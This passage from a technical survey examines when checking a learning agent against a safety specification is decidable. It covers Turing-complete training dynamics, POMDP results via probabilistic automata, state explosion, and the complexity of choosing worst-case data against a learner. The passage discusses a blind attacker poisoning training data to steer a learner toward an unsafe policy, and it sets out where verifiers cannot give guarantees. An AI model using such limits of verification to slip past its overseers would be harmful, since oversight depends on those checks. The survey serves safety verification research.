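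Welper gives two versions. The simpler one has a corner for every possible configuration of the machine, including the contents of its tapes. For a machine with 10 control states and two tapes of 100 cells, that takes about 1.6 × 10⁶⁵ corners. Welper calls this version questionable because a network of that size could store the answer for every possible input. The other version has corners only for the control state and the symbols under the heads, and keeps the tapes and head positions in separate weights. The same machine needs layers about 440 units wide, plus room for the training labels. But in this version the loss no longer falls at every step, and the step size must be fixed.

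To read from the tape or write to it, training has to make two stored values equal. A squared error between them would move both towards each other, which could corrupt the one that should stay the same. Welper therefore uses stop-gradients, a standard feature of deep-learning software that treats part of a formula as a constant when computing slopes. The training step copies a symbol from the tape into the machine's state when it holds the tape constant, and writes to the tape when it holds the state constant.

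The main theorem assumes that the machine halts on every input and uses limited tape, so running it shows where training leads. Welper adds that the network could in principle have infinitely many tape weights, which would give an ordinary Turing machine. Deciding whether training ever meets its stopping criterion is then the halting problem. Unlike the two-parameter learner, which needs two weights with unlimited digits, this network needs an unlimited number of weights that each hold one symbol.

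Training can carry out long computations even with limited precision. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (Abbe and Sandon, 2020) proves that stochastic gradient descent on one example at a time can match any learning algorithm that runs in polynomial time, provided it starts from specially constructed weights. The number of digits per weight only has to grow polynomially, and the result still holds with some noise in the gradients.

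Gradient descent on the full dataset is weaker when there is noise. For example, it cannot learn parities, where the label depends on whether a hidden subset of the inputs contains an odd number of −1s. Averaged over all the data, the gradient is almost the same whichever subset is the right one, and the noise hides the small difference that remains. This result is about what a learner can learn, so it doesn't show that such a learner can be verified. But the two-parameter learner depends on data acting as precise instructions, and the result suggests that averaging and noise make this harder.

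### Learners that play against each other

A learner's environment may consist of other learners. Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras (2022), in *No-Regret Learning in Games is Turing Complete*, proved that even a very simple rule can then simulate any Turing machine. They considered replicator dynamics, a model from evolutionary theory in which successful actions become more common. Let xᵢ be the probability of action i and let A be a table of payoffs. Both players start with the same strategy and update it in the same way, so a single list x describes both:

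dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ · ((Ax)ᵢ − xᵀAx)

The bracket is the payoff of action i minus the average payoff. If an action does better than average, its probability rises.

The proof starts from a system of polynomial equations that Cardona and colleagues built in work on fluid flow. The system describes a point moving on a sphere in 18-dimensional space, and the point enters a certain region if and only if a universal Turing machine halts. Andrade and colleagues extend the equations to the space around the sphere and shift them so that every coordinate stays positive. This lets them use a method from their earlier paper to translate the equations exactly into replicator dynamics for some payoff table. The game has at most about 1.25 × 10¹⁷ actions, though they expect far fewer would be enough. The payoff table encodes the universal machine, and the starting strategy encodes its program and input. If a specification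 forbids the strategies that correspond to halting, no algorithm can decide for every starting strategy whether the learners will violate it.

Replicator dynamics is a no-regret rule, which means in the long run each player earns on average at least as much as the best single action would have earned. So a guarantee of good average performance doesn't make the learner's path decidable.

Andrade and colleagues also conclude that no algorithm can decide in general whether learners in games converge to an equilibrium, since convergence is a special case of reachability. This conclusion needs a further argument, because a special case of an undecidable question can be decidable. The regions in their proof represent the contents of a tape, and the proof doesn't connect them with equilibria.

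The earlier paper, *Learning in Matrix Games can be Arbitrarily Complex* (Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras, 2021), shows that replicator dynamics can approximate essentially any smooth dynamical system. One example is the Lorenz system, known for the "butterfly effect", in which tiny differences at the start grow until prediction fails. Unlike this kind of chaos, undecidability is a problem even when we know the starting point exactly.

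These results assume that strategies change continuously, whereas real learners update in steps. The step-by-step counterpart of replicator dynamics is multiplicative weights, which multiplies the probability of each action by a factor that grows with its payoff and then rescales. Each step departs slightly from the continuous path, and the bound on the total error grows exponentially with the number of steps. For any number k, small enough learning steps can simulate every machine whose outcome is determined within k steps. But we can find those outcomes by running the machines for k steps, so this does not establish undecidability. Andrade and colleagues did not determine whether multiplicative weights can simulate every Turing machine, and the question still seems to be open.

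The two-parameter learner works in discrete steps, but its environment has a control state and can supply a different loss at each step. In a matrix game the payoffs never change, so the learners' strategies have to store both the control state and the tape.

### Agents with fixed weights and a hidden state

An agent can also carry out computations in its memory m while its weights stay fixed. A recurrent neural network, for example, passes a list of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next. *A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks* (Bates, 2026) presents software that turns the description of a Turing machine into a recurrent network or a transformer. The network simulates the machine exactly and needs no training.

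Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, examine what this means for verifying agents against specifications in linear temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "eventually". If a specification covers a fixed number of steps, the problem is decidable, because it reduces to a finite set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. If it covers an unlimited run, the problem is undecidable. The proof, in the full version of the paper, uses an environment that only copies the agent's last action into its own next state. All the computing takes place in the agent's hidden state, and no algorithm can decide in general whether the first number in the agent's action will ever exceed a given threshold.

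They also point out an error in an earlier undecidability proof for agents without memory. That proof relies on building a step function out of finitely many continuous operations, which is impossible because a step function jumps from one value to another. The two-parameter learner avoids this problem because its choice between separate actions provides the jump.

Hosseini and colleagues then verified several trained agents anyway. One recurrent policy, with two layers of 16 units, balances a pole on a moving cart. For each of the four angles they tried, their program took under 12 seconds to find invariants showing that the policy keeps the pole within that angle, and the cart near the centre, forever. The proofs apply to a simplified, piecewise-linear model of the physics. For another policy, with a single layer of 32 units, two of the four checks reached the 10,000-second time limit without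 finishing.

Even decidable questions could take a long time to answer. For an agent landing a spacecraft, the program needed at most 15 seconds to check the craft's tilt after three steps, but between 396 and 553 seconds to check it after ten.

### Precision, time and contrived cases

All these undecidability proofs need unlimited memory, and most of them get it from numbers with unlimited digits. Real computers round such numbers. A 64-bit floating-point number has 53 significant binary digits, so the two-parameter learner starts to lose symbols once the 1s on either side of its tape span more than 53 cells. Small errors also grow, because each pop doubles them. With 64-bit numbers there are at most 2¹²⁸ ≈ 3.4 × 10³⁸ pairs of x and y, so the coupled system is finite and reachability is decidable in principle.

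However, a learner can have unlimited memory without unlimited precision. An agent that keeps adding text to an external store has no fixed limit on what it remembers, nor does a Q-learning agent whose counts can grow forever. A real disk eventually fills up, but its limit is too large to help a verifier much.

The proofs also assume an unlimited number of updates. If a specification covers only the first million updates, we can check whether the two-parameter learner meets it by running those updates. For a learner whose data are uncertain, we may have to check a vast number of runs, but the question is still decidable if each update has finitely many outcomes that a computer can calculate exactly. A developer who retires or re-certifies an agent after a fixed number of updates therefore avoids this form of undecidability.

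A particular learner may be easy to verify even if it belongs to an undecidable class. Suppose the two-parameter learner's environment contains a machine that writes 1 and moves right when it reads 0, and halts when it reads 1. On a blank tape, y stays at 0 while x runs through 0, 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on. The learner reaches infinitely many parameter values, and the environment contains an instruction that would make it unsafe. But its safety can be proved in one line, because "x is at least 0 and below 1, y is 0, and the machine has not halted" is an invariant.

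No sound proof system can prove safety for every safe starting point of the learner with the universal machine. If one could, we could solve the halting problem by searching through its proofs while running the learner. The standard example of a safe case without a proof is a machine that searches for a contradiction in the proof system itself. A delivery robot's learning rule is unlikely to contain such a search by accident.

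Developers also choose the learning rule, so they can pick one whose updates are simple enough that they can prove an invariant. Storing parameters with a fixed number of digits rules out the constructions that need unlimited precision. But even with finitely many parameter values, some questions about probability remain undecidable if the learner cannot see the whole state of its environment.

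## How hidden information makes even a finite learner undecidable

A learner with finitely many parameter values cannot store an unbounded tape, so it cannot simulate a Turing machine the way the two-parameter learner does. If its environment is also finite and fully known, the two together form a finite Markov chain, and a computer can calculate the exact probability that the chain ever reaches a bad state. The problem becomes undecidable again when some part of the system, such as a data source picking what to send next, is free to choose but cannot see the whole state.

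### Checking one policy and searching all of them

Let v(z) be the probability that a run from state z ever reaches a bad state. It is 1 if z is bad, and otherwise it is an average over the next states:

v(z) = Σ P(z → z′) · v(z′)

The true probabilities are the smallest non-negative solution of these equations. *Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2024) uses this standard fact in its proofs. A computer can find the solution in polynomial time. This works even if the policy cannot see the state, because the verifier has the model and can track the state itself. For example, a policy with four memory values in a POMDP with 50 states gives a Markov chain with 200 states.

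The hard part is finding the worst policy. In an MDP the chooser sees the state, and linear programming finds the highest probability of failure in polynomial time. In a POMDP the best next action can depend on everything the chooser has done and observed so far, so no finite list of candidates is sure to contain the worst policy.

In a small example from Asadi and colleagues, policies can bring the probability of failure as close to 1 as one likes, but no policy reaches 1. The example can be pictured as a hidden switch that is initially off. The action "wait" turns the switch on with probability 1/2 and never turns it off. The action "commit" ends the run, with a failure if the switch is on and harmlessly if it is off. If the chooser waits n times and then commits, the run fails with probability 1 − 1/2ⁿ, which approaches 1 as n grows.

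### What Madani, Hanks and Condon proved

*On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* (Madani, Hanks and Condon, 2003) proves that no algorithm can compute the highest probability of reaching a given set of states in every finite partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) when run length is unlimited. For a verifier, the set contains the bad states, and this probability is the worst-case probability of failure.

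The proof uses probabilistic automata. Such an automaton has finitely many states, some of them accepting, and reads a word one letter at a time. Each letter σ has a table M_σ of probabilities for moving from one state to another. If π is the starting distribution and f is a column with 1 for accepting states and 0 for the rest, the automaton accepts the word σ₁σ₂…σₘ with probability

π · M_σ₁ · M_σ₂ · … · M_σₘ · f

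The emptiness problem is to decide whether a probabilistic automaton accepts any word with probability above a threshold λ. Fijalkow (2017) links this problem to POMDPs in *Undecidability Results for Probabilistic Automata*. A chooser that observes nothing must fix its sequence of actions in advance, and that sequence is a word.

Masakazu Nasu and Namio Honda proved in 1969 that the emptiness problem for probabilistic finite automata is undecidable. Rote (2024), in *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable*, found that later papers almost always credit a textbook by Azaria Paz instead. Such an automaton has finitely many states, but the probabilities of being in them can have any number of digits, and those digits can store information as a Turing machine's tape does.

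Fijalkow presents a short proof that starts from Post's correspondence problem, another classic undecidable question. It gives us a list of word pairs, each of which we may use as often as we like. We have to decide whether some non-empty sequence of pairs makes the first words, joined together, equal to the second words joined together. Take this list:

| Pair | First word | Second word |
|---|---|---|
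| 1 | 1 | 101 |
| 2 | 10 | 00 |
| 3 | 011 | 11 |

The sequence 1, 3, 2, 3 is a solution, because both sides give 101110011. Some lists have no solution, and no algorithm can tell which lists do. The proof turns any such list into an automaton in three steps:

1. **Turn a word into a probability.** The automaton flips a fair coin at each binary digit. On heads it stops, and accepts if the digit is 1. On tails it reads on, and it rejects if the digits run out. It therefore accepts 101 with probability 1/2 + 0/4 + 1/8 = 5/8, which is the binary fraction 0.101.
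2. **Compare two words.** The letters are now the numbers of the pairs. A coin flip at the start decides whether the automaton follows the first words or the second words, and for the second words it swaps accepting and rejecting. If the joined words have the fractions p and q, it accepts with probability a = p/2 + (1 − q)/2. This is 1/2 exactly when p = q. A small change to the encoding ensures that different words never give the same fraction.
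3. **Turn equality into a threshold.** Two independent copies read the same letters, and the combined automaton accepts if the first copy accepts and the second rejects. The probability is a(1 − a), which is 1/4 if a = 1/2 and lower otherwise.

For the sequence 1, 3, 2, 3, both fractions are 371/512, so the result is exactly 1/4. Pair 1 alone gives p = 1/2, q = 5/8 and a = 7/16, so the result is about 0.246. Some non-empty word therefore reaches 1/4 if and only if the list has a solution.

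The problem remains undecidable even when the gap is much larger than the one between 0.246 and 0.25. Fijalkow shows this with a second construction, which amplifies small differences. Suppose an automaton accepts some word with probability a. A new automaton starts with a fair coin flip that sends it to one of two sides, L or R, and then runs the word n times. On each run it stays in L with probability a, or in R with probability 1 − a, and otherwise it goes back to the start. If it stays on the same side for all n runs, it accepts in L and rejects in R. The odds in favour of L are (a / (1 − a))ⁿ to 1. With a = 0.6 and n = 10, they are about 58 to 1. If a is at most 1/2 for every word, L is never more likely than R.

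If the old automaton accepts some word with probability above 1/2, the new automaton's acceptance probability therefore gets arbitrarily close to 1 with enough attempts. Otherwise, it never exceeds 1/2. No algorithm can determine which case holds.

Approximation is therefore impossible too. *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* (Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) cites Madani, Hanks and Condon's result as ruling out even a fixed error of 1/3. A construction in Rote's survey, originally by Anne Condon and Richard Lipton, implies the same for any fixed error below 1/2. For any small ε, it produces automata that either accept some word with probability above 1 − ε or accept every word with probability below ε, and no algorithm can always tell which. If ε is small enough, an estimate with a guaranteed error below 1/2 would separate the two cases. For POMDPs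 in general, no algorithm can therefore guarantee a smaller error than always answering 1/2, which is never wrong by more than 1/2.

### A data source that cannot see the parameters

These results apply directly to a learner with finitely many parameter values and random updates. Suppose the data source can send a few kinds of data in any order but sees neither the parameters nor anything the learner does. It could be an attacker who plants text on web pages that the learner will train on, and who has no access to the learner itself. Every part of the automaton then has a counterpart:

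| Probabilistic automaton | Learner |
|---|---|
| State | Parameter value |
| Letter | Kind of data |
| Table of a letter | Random update after that kind of data |
| Starting distribution | Random initial parameters |
| Accepting state | Parameter value with an unsafe policy |
| Word | Data sequence |

The acceptance probability of a word is the probability that the learner has an unsafe policy after that data sequence. The emptiness problem is the question of whether some sequence makes this probability exceed λ. Conversely, every probabilistic automaton describes a learner of this kind, so no algorithm can answer the question for all such learners. Fijalkow's amplified automaton never leaves its accepting state once it enters it, so it is also undecidable whether the source can make the learner ever adopt an unsafe policy with probability above λ.

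Verification can be undecidable even for a very small learner. In *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness Is Undecidable for a Fixed Automaton*, Rote constructs an automaton with seven states and six letters whose transition tables are fixed, so only the starting distribution varies. As a learner, this is one fixed rule with seven parameter values and six kinds of data. Every table entry is positive, so a single update can turn any value into any other, and the unsafe policy is always reachable. But no algorithm can decide, for every starting distribution, whether some data sequence gives that policy a probability above 1/7.

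This particular learner should not worry anyone much. Each of its tables is a weighted average that gives 99 per cent of the weight to a uniformly random jump, so after a few updates the unsafe policy's probability is very close to 1/7 whatever the source sends. The only thing that is hard to determine is which side of 1/7 it falls on. A verifier with a threshold of 0.15 would only need to examine short sequences. The automata with a gap between ε and 1 − ε do not have this weakness.

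Several of the argument's premises can be challenged, such as the assumption that the source chooses its data. If the data instead come at random from a fixed, known distribution, we can average the tables, and the learner becomes a Markov chain whose failure probability is easy to compute.

Another premise is that the updates are truly random. Fijalkow and colleagues point out that only finitely many beliefs can occur if the initial parameters are random but every later step, including what the source observes, is deterministic. The problem then reduces to a finite but exponentially large MDP. Most software draws random numbers from a generator that is deterministic once seeded, so many real learners fit this description if the coupled state includes the generator. The question is then decidable in principle for these learners, but a 64-bit seed alone gives about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible starting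 states.

Most sources are also not completely blind, since users see what an agent does. But letting the chooser see part of the state does not make the general question easier, because the general case includes POMDPs in which that part carries no information.

### A learner that can acquire any finite memory

Information can also be hidden from the learner itself. Suppose the agent acts in a finite POMDP and its learning rule can extend the policy's memory, as might happen if the agent learns by rewriting its own control program. A finite-memory controller has a finite set of memory values, a rule that picks an action from the current memory value and observation, and a rule that updates the memory. Assume that for every such controller, some data lead the learner to it. The verification task is to find an upper bound on the failure probability of every reachable policy, with each policy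 frozen and run from the beginning.

This bound is the same as the worst case over all policies. If a policy with unlimited memory fails with probability p, then for any small δ it fails within some finite number of steps n with probability at least p − δ. A controller with finite memory can copy the policy for those n steps by storing its first n observations and actions. The failure probabilities of the worst reachable policies therefore come arbitrarily close to the number that Madani, Hanks and Condon proved uncomputable. *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives* (2013) also notes that restricting the controller to finite memory leaves the question undecidable.

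A program can still find violations by listing all deterministic controllers with one memory value, then two, and so on, and solving the linear equations for each. If the worst case is above the threshold λ, the program will eventually find a controller that proves it. If the system is safe, the search never ends, and as with other undecidable reachability questions, no algorithm can confirm safety in every safe case.

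The number of controllers to search also grows quickly with memory. With A actions, O observations and k memory values, there are (A·k)^(k·O) deterministic controllers. For two actions and two observations, that is 4, 256, 46,656 and about 16.8 million controllers for k = 1, 2, 3 and 4.

Stopping the search early can give the wrong answer. In the hidden switch example, suppose the specification allows a failure probability of at most 0.99. A deterministic controller with seven memory values can wait at most six times before it commits, which gives a failure probability of 63/64 ≈ 0.984, so a search that stops at seven memory values finds no violation. A controller with eight memory values can wait seven times and fails with probability 127/128 ≈ 0.992, which exceeds the limit.

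The obvious objection is that few learners can reach every finite-memory controller. If a learner stores a table with one action for each observation, its policies have no memory at all, and there are finitely many of them to check. A recurrent network with a fixed number of digits has a fixed, though huge, number of memory values. Asadi and colleagues compare the general problem with the problem for a constant amount of memory:

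| Can some policy cause a failure… | Any policy | Constant memory |
|---|---|---|
| with probability 1? | EXPTIME-complete | NP-complete |
| with probability as close to 1 as one likes? | Undecidable | NP-complete |
| with probability at least λ? | Undecidable | ETR-complete |

EXPTIME is the class of questions that a computer can answer in exponential time. Its hardest members, the EXPTIME-complete ones, have no polynomial-time algorithm. ETR stands for the existential theory of the reals, the problem of deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. ETR lies between NP and PSPACE (Bovy, Probine and colleagues, 2026, *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs*). The last row is the important one for a verifier with a threshold, because it shows that a limit on memory makes an undecidable question decidable, though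 still difficult.

A limit on the learner's memory can be a fact about the system, because the developer chooses the learner's architecture, but a limit on an attacker's memory is an assumption. In *Verification of indefinite-horizon POMDPs*, Bork, Junges and colleagues (2020) similarly warn against assuming small memory for adversarial policies.

### Easier questions about the same system

Both arguments, like the Turing-machine proofs, depend on runs of unlimited length. If the number of steps is fixed, the chooser has only finitely many deterministic plans to check, though the computation required grows quickly with the number of steps.

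Discounting, which gives later events less weight, has a similar effect. Beyond some point the remaining steps hardly matter, so an algorithm can approximate the result as closely as one likes. But Bork and colleagues object that discounting underestimates late failures. An agent that learns for years has plenty of time to fail late, and with a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a certain failure at step 500 counts as a probability of only about 0.7 per cent.

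If a verifier only needs to know whether failure is possible at all, the exact probabilities don't matter, and an ordinary graph search over the finitely many states can answer this. This is the right test for a specification that allows no risk. It is useless for a learner like Rote's, where every policy has positive probability after every update, or for one that explores at random.

A small change to the question can change whether it is decidable. It is decidable whether the chooser can make failure certain, but undecidable whether it can make failure arbitrarily close to certain. In the hidden switch example, the chooser can make failure arbitrarily close to certain but cannot make it certain.

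According to Fijalkow and colleagues, algorithms can approximate the highest probability of avoiding bad states forever in every finite POMDP. A developer could therefore estimate how safe a learner would stay with the best possible data, but in general no algorithm can estimate how much harm the worst data could do.

### Letting the source see everything

A verifier can avoid the problem of hidden information by pretending that the source sees the whole coupled state. The system is then an MDP, and the worst-case failure probability is computable in polynomial time. This is sound because a source that sees everything can ignore what it sees, so it can do everything that a blind source can. For random initial parameters with distribution π, this gives

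worst case for a blind source ≤ Σ π(θ) · (worst case for a seeing source that starts at θ)

If the right-hand side meets the specification, the learner is also safe against the blind source; otherwise, the result is inconclusive.

How much the relaxed check loses depends on how useful the hidden information is to the source. Suppose a learner flips a fair coin when it starts and stores "left" or "right". The source can send left data or right data. If the first item matches the stored side, the learner permanently adopts an unsafe policy. Otherwise, it permanently adopts a safe one. A source that cannot see the stored side causes a failure with probability 1/2 whatever it sends. A source that can see it sends the matching item and always causes a failure. If the specification allows failure with probability up to 0.6, the learner satisfies it against a source that cannot see the stored side,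 but the relaxed check cannot show this because it assumes the source can.

For a specification that allows no failure, the relaxation gives the same answer as the original problem. If failure is possible with a seeing source, some run ends in failure, and a blind source could happen to send the same data in the same order.

Bork and colleagues developed a way to tighten the upper bound that comes from assuming the policy sees the state. In one of their examples, a POMDP with nine states, a policy that sees the state reaches the target with certainty, so this bound is 1. The best memoryless policy that uses only the observations reaches the target with probability about 0.58, and a policy that takes a different first action and then has no memory reaches it with probability about 0.64. The highest probability for any policy that sees only observations is between 0.65 and 0.7, so the bound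 of 1 is far too high.

Their program calculates the worst case at a finite set of beliefs and interpolates between them. The true worst case is a convex function of the belief, so straight lines between its points never run below it, and the estimate is never too low. For the coin learner, if the set contains only the beliefs "certainly left" and "certainly right", the failure probability at both is 1, and interpolation gives 1 for the fair coin too. Adding the belief in the middle lowers the bound to the correct value of 1/2. In general, these bounds are not guaranteed to converge to the true value, and by Madani, Hanks and Condon's theorem, no refinement of the method could guarantee convergence for every POMDP.

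### POMDPs for which algorithms exist

Researchers have therefore looked for classes of POMDPs that avoid the general result, such as revealing POMDPs. *Revelations* (Belly, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2024) traces the undecidability to information loss that builds up over time, and studies systems in which the chooser keeps regaining full knowledge of the state. In a strongly revealing POMDP, every time the system enters a state, there is a positive probability that a signal announces it. After an announcement, the belief is a single state and all the digits it had accumulated are lost, so the chooser can no longer rely on it as an endless tape.

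*Revealing POMDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for this class, an exponential-time algorithm can approximate the worst-case probability of reaching a bad state. It also proves that if the chooser can get as close to certainty as it likes, it can achieve certainty. This holds for the hidden switch because, if each step has some chance of revealing the switch, the chooser can wait until it sees that the switch is on and then commit. A follow-up, *The Complexity of Approximating the Value in Revealing POMDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and Lurie, 2026), extends the approximation to long-run averages, such as the share of time a learner spends with an unsafe policy. Its practical example is a sensor that reports either the exact value or nothing.

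From the source's point of view, a learner belongs to this class if its operators publish everything it stores with some fixed probability after each update. Regular publication also works. If the operators publish the full state after every thousandth update, we can treat each block of a thousand updates as one step of an MDP whose actions are complete plans for the block. The number of plans is very large but finite. Publishing the state makes the learner easier to verify, but it also helps attackers, who can use the parameters to choose more harmful data.

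In 2026, Fijalkow and colleagues introduced another class, posterior-deterministic POMDPs, in which the current state, the action and the next observation together determine the next state. Once a chooser knows the state, it therefore always knows it. For every POMDP of this kind, their algorithm approximates the highest probability of reaching a target to any desired precision. It explores the possible beliefs as a tree and keeps lower and upper bounds on this probability, which converge.

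The class covers systems in which the hidden part never changes. It includes a system where the source sees every update but does not know which of five learning rates the developer chose. It also includes a system where the environment is one of finitely many, each with a known prior probability, and everything except the environment's identity is visible. It generally excludes a learner whose random updates are invisible to the source, because one such update can turn a known parameter value into several possible ones.

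An approximation is enough for most verification. If the true worst case is 4 per cent and the specification allows 5, an estimate with an error below half a percentage point is enough to show that the specification is met. Approximation fails only if the worst case lies exactly on the threshold, which a developer can avoid by slightly changing the design or the threshold.

The table lists what is known for systems with finitely many states. Runs can be of any length unless the table gives a limit. "Worst case" means the highest probability of failure the chooser can cause.

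| Assumption | Question | Is there an algorithm? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing is left to choose | Probability of failure | Yes, in polynomial time |
| The chooser sees the whole state | Worst case | Yes, in polynomial time |
| The chooser sees part of the state or nothing | Worst case | No, not even with a guaranteed error below 1/2 |
| The chooser sees part of the state or nothing | Is failure possible at all? | Yes, by graph search |
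| The chooser sees part of the state or nothing | Can failure be certain? | Yes, in exponential time |
| The chooser sees part of the state or nothing | Can failure come as close to certain as one likes? | No |
| The chooser can have any finite amount of memory | Worst case | No, but a search finds every violation |
| The chooser has a fixed amount of memory | Does the worst case reach λ? | Yes (ETR-complete) |
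| The run has a fixed number of steps | Worst case | Yes |
| Only the starting state is random | Worst case | Yes, through an exponentially large MDP |
| Each visited state may be announced (strongly revealing) | Worst case, approximately | Yes, in exponential time |
| A known state stays known (posterior-deterministic) | Worst case, approximately | Yes |

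## How the state space grows when everything is finite

A real learner stores its parameters in a fixed number of bits, so if its environment is finite, the coupled system is finite too. If the data source can observe the whole state, an algorithm can compute the worst case in time polynomial in the number of states. But the number of states can double with every bit the learner stores.

### Counting the states

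If the environment has |S| states and the learner has n parameters of b bits each, the coupled system has up to |S| · 2ⁿᵇ states. Clarke, Klieber and colleagues (2012) call this kind of growth the state explosion problem. In *State explosion*, Tripakis (2019) compares a circuit with ten one-bit memory elements, which has 1,024 states and is easy for a modern model checker, with the smallest cache of a single processor core, which has more than 2⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ states.

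Even tiny learners are closer to the cache than to the circuit. A network with one input, 32 hidden units and one output has 97 weights, counting biases. The common optimiser Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, and many agents also keep a replay buffer:

| What the learner stores | Bits | Possible contents |
|---|---|---|
| 97 weights of 32 bits | 3,104 | about 10⁹³⁴ |
| The weights and Adam's averages | 9,312 | about 10²⁸⁰³ |
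| All of these and 10,000 past experiences of 320 bits | 3,209,312 | about 10 to the power of 966,000 |

For comparison, Gross and Spieker's full check of 40,960 states took about 22 minutes.

These numbers are upper limits. A learner may reach only a small part of the space, but that part can also grow exponentially. In the two-action learner, which moves a value halfway towards each reward, every sequence of k rewards gives a different binary fraction, so after k updates one value can be any of 2ᵏ numbers. For k = 53 that is about 9 × 10¹⁵, and a 64-bit floating-point number can represent all of them exactly. Yet the learner has only two greedy policies, "always a" and "always b".

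### Short descriptions of huge systems

A verifier receives a program that computes the next state from the current one, not a list of 10⁹³⁴ states. *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* (Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, 1998) distinguishes flat descriptions, which list every state, from compact ones, which describe a state by the values of several variables. A compact description can be exponentially shorter, so a problem that is easy relative to the length of the list can be very hard relative to the length of the program.

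Reachability, for example, is easy on an explicitly listed graph but PSPACE-complete on a compactly described one, as *The complexity gap in the static analysis of cache accesses grows* (2022) explains. A polynomial-time algorithm for the compact case would therefore imply P = NP.

Checking whether a bad state is reachable needs little memory. *A P Systems Variant for Reasoning about Sequential Controllability of Boolean Networks* (2023) gives a short proof of this for systems of yes-or-no variables. N bits have 2ᴺ states, so if a bad state is reachable, some run reaches it within 2ᴺ steps. A program that could guess the right moves would need to store only the current state and a step counter.

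Savitch's theorem shows how to remove the guessing. To find out whether z can reach z′ within 2ᴺ steps, the program tries every state as a midpoint and checks whether each half is possible within 2ᴺ⁻¹ steps. It splits each half in the same way until only single steps remain. It must store one midpoint for each of N levels, which takes N² bits. For the 97 weights, this is about 1.2 megabytes, but the program has 10⁹³⁴ midpoints to try at the top level alone.

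The problem is harder still if updates are random and the source can see everything. Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk report that, for compact descriptions, deciding whether a chooser can reach a target with probability above a threshold is EXPTIME-complete. This lower bound holds whether or not P = NP. Limiting runs to a polynomial number of steps makes the problem PSPACE-complete.

A large step limit can make a problem hard to solve even when the states are listed. *On the Complexity of Value Iteration* (2018) proves that finding an optimal choice in an MDP is EXPTIME-complete if the number of steps is part of the input and written in binary. A limit of a billion updates takes only 30 binary digits to write, but the usual method works backwards through all billion steps. The theorem implies that no algorithm can solve every such problem in time polynomial in the length of the input.

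Hidden information makes even short runs hard. For a listed system and a number of steps no larger than its description, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, found these results for computing the best policy:

| What the chooser sees | Complexity |
|---|---|
| The whole state | P-complete (polynomial time) |
| Nothing | NP-complete |
| Part of the state | PSPACE-complete |

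A plan that ignores observations is easier to analyse than one that reacts to them, because it is just a list of actions, which a computer can write down and check. A plan that reacts to observations needs an action for every possible history, and with two possible observations per step there are more than a billion histories of 30 steps.

A learner is itself a policy with a short description, and its choices depend on a long history. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* shows that for such policies, even calculating the expected reward over a finite run is PP-complete. The class PP lies between NP and PSPACE and includes problems such as deciding whether a randomised program outputs "yes" more than half the time. So an exact failure probability can be hard to compute even when the data source makes no choices.

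Estimating the probability of failure is much easier. By a standard statistical bound, about 18,450 independent simulated runs are enough to estimate it to within one percentage point with 95 per cent confidence, however many states there are. However, the estimate applies only to one known data source, and the sample would probably not include a failure that happens once in a million runs.

### Ordinary training can be a hard computation

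*On the Computational Power of Online Gradient Descent* (Chatziafratis, Roughgarden and Wang, 2018) proves that predicting the outcome of a very common kind of training is PSPACE-complete. The learner is a support vector machine, which classifies a data point x by the sign of the weighted sum w·x. The correct label y is 1 or −1. If y(w·x) is below 1, the learner adds yx to its weights w, and if it is above 1, the learner leaves them unchanged. The learner cycles through the data in a fixed order, and the problem is to predict whether its first weight ever becomes positive.

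In their construction, a weight of 1 stands for "true", −1 for "false" and 0 for a bit that the learner has not computed yet. The data points act as instructions. For example, two points that affect only one weight will reset it to 0, whatever bit it held:

| | If the weight was −1 | If the weight was 1 |
|---|---|---|
| After x = −2, y = 1 | −1 | −1 |
| After x = 1, y = 1 | 0 | 0 |

For the first point, a weight of −1 gives y(w·x) = 2, so nothing changes. A weight of 1 gives −2, so the learner adds −2 to it. Other short sequences copy bits or compute NAND, which is enough to build any circuit. Each pass through the data applies a circuit to its own previous output, and the first weight becomes positive if a particular output ever appears. If a positive first weight makes the policy unsafe, verifying this learner is PSPACE-complete.

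The same holds for networks with one hidden layer. The support vector machine's weights also end up close to a single point, so the learner appears to have almost converged while its small movements continue the computation. Finding some point where gradient descent would stop is a different problem. *The Complexity of Gradient Descent* (Fearnley, Hollender and colleagues, 2020) places it in a class believed to be much easier, since any such point is a valid answer and a computer can quickly check a candidate.

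Chatziafratis and colleagues also identify an exception, which is when every loss is quadratic in the weights. Each update then multiplies the weights by a fixed matrix and adds a constant, so one can combine the updates from a whole pass through the data into a single matrix and square it repeatedly. For 1,000 data points, about 1,060 matrix multiplications give the approximate weights after a trillion updates.

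This shortcut works only if the order of the data does not depend on the learner's actions. The two-parameter learner that simulates a Turing machine also has quadratic losses, but in its environment the next loss depends on the agent's action.

### Finding the worst data for a known learner

Suppose an attacker knows the learning rule and chooses what the learner experiences for T rounds. A verifier wants to know how much harm the worst sequence of experiences can do. Game theorists study the same problem, but they call the attacker an "optimiser", and its payoff corresponds to the harm.

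Most of the results in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (2019) concern mean-based learners, which rarely play an action whose total past payoff is well below another's. Deng, Schneider and Sivan observed that these totals are essentially the learner's state, so steering the learner is a control problem with one dimension for each of its actions. They left open how hard this problem is to solve.

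In *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners*, Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman (2025) studied how hard it is to find the best sequence of actions against a learner that uses multiplicative weights. They showed that, unless P = NP, there is a constant c > 0 such that no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a sequence whose payoff over T rounds is within cT of the best. The shortfall per round therefore does not vanish in longer games. They proved this by encoding a version of the travelling salesman problem in which every distance is 1 or 2.

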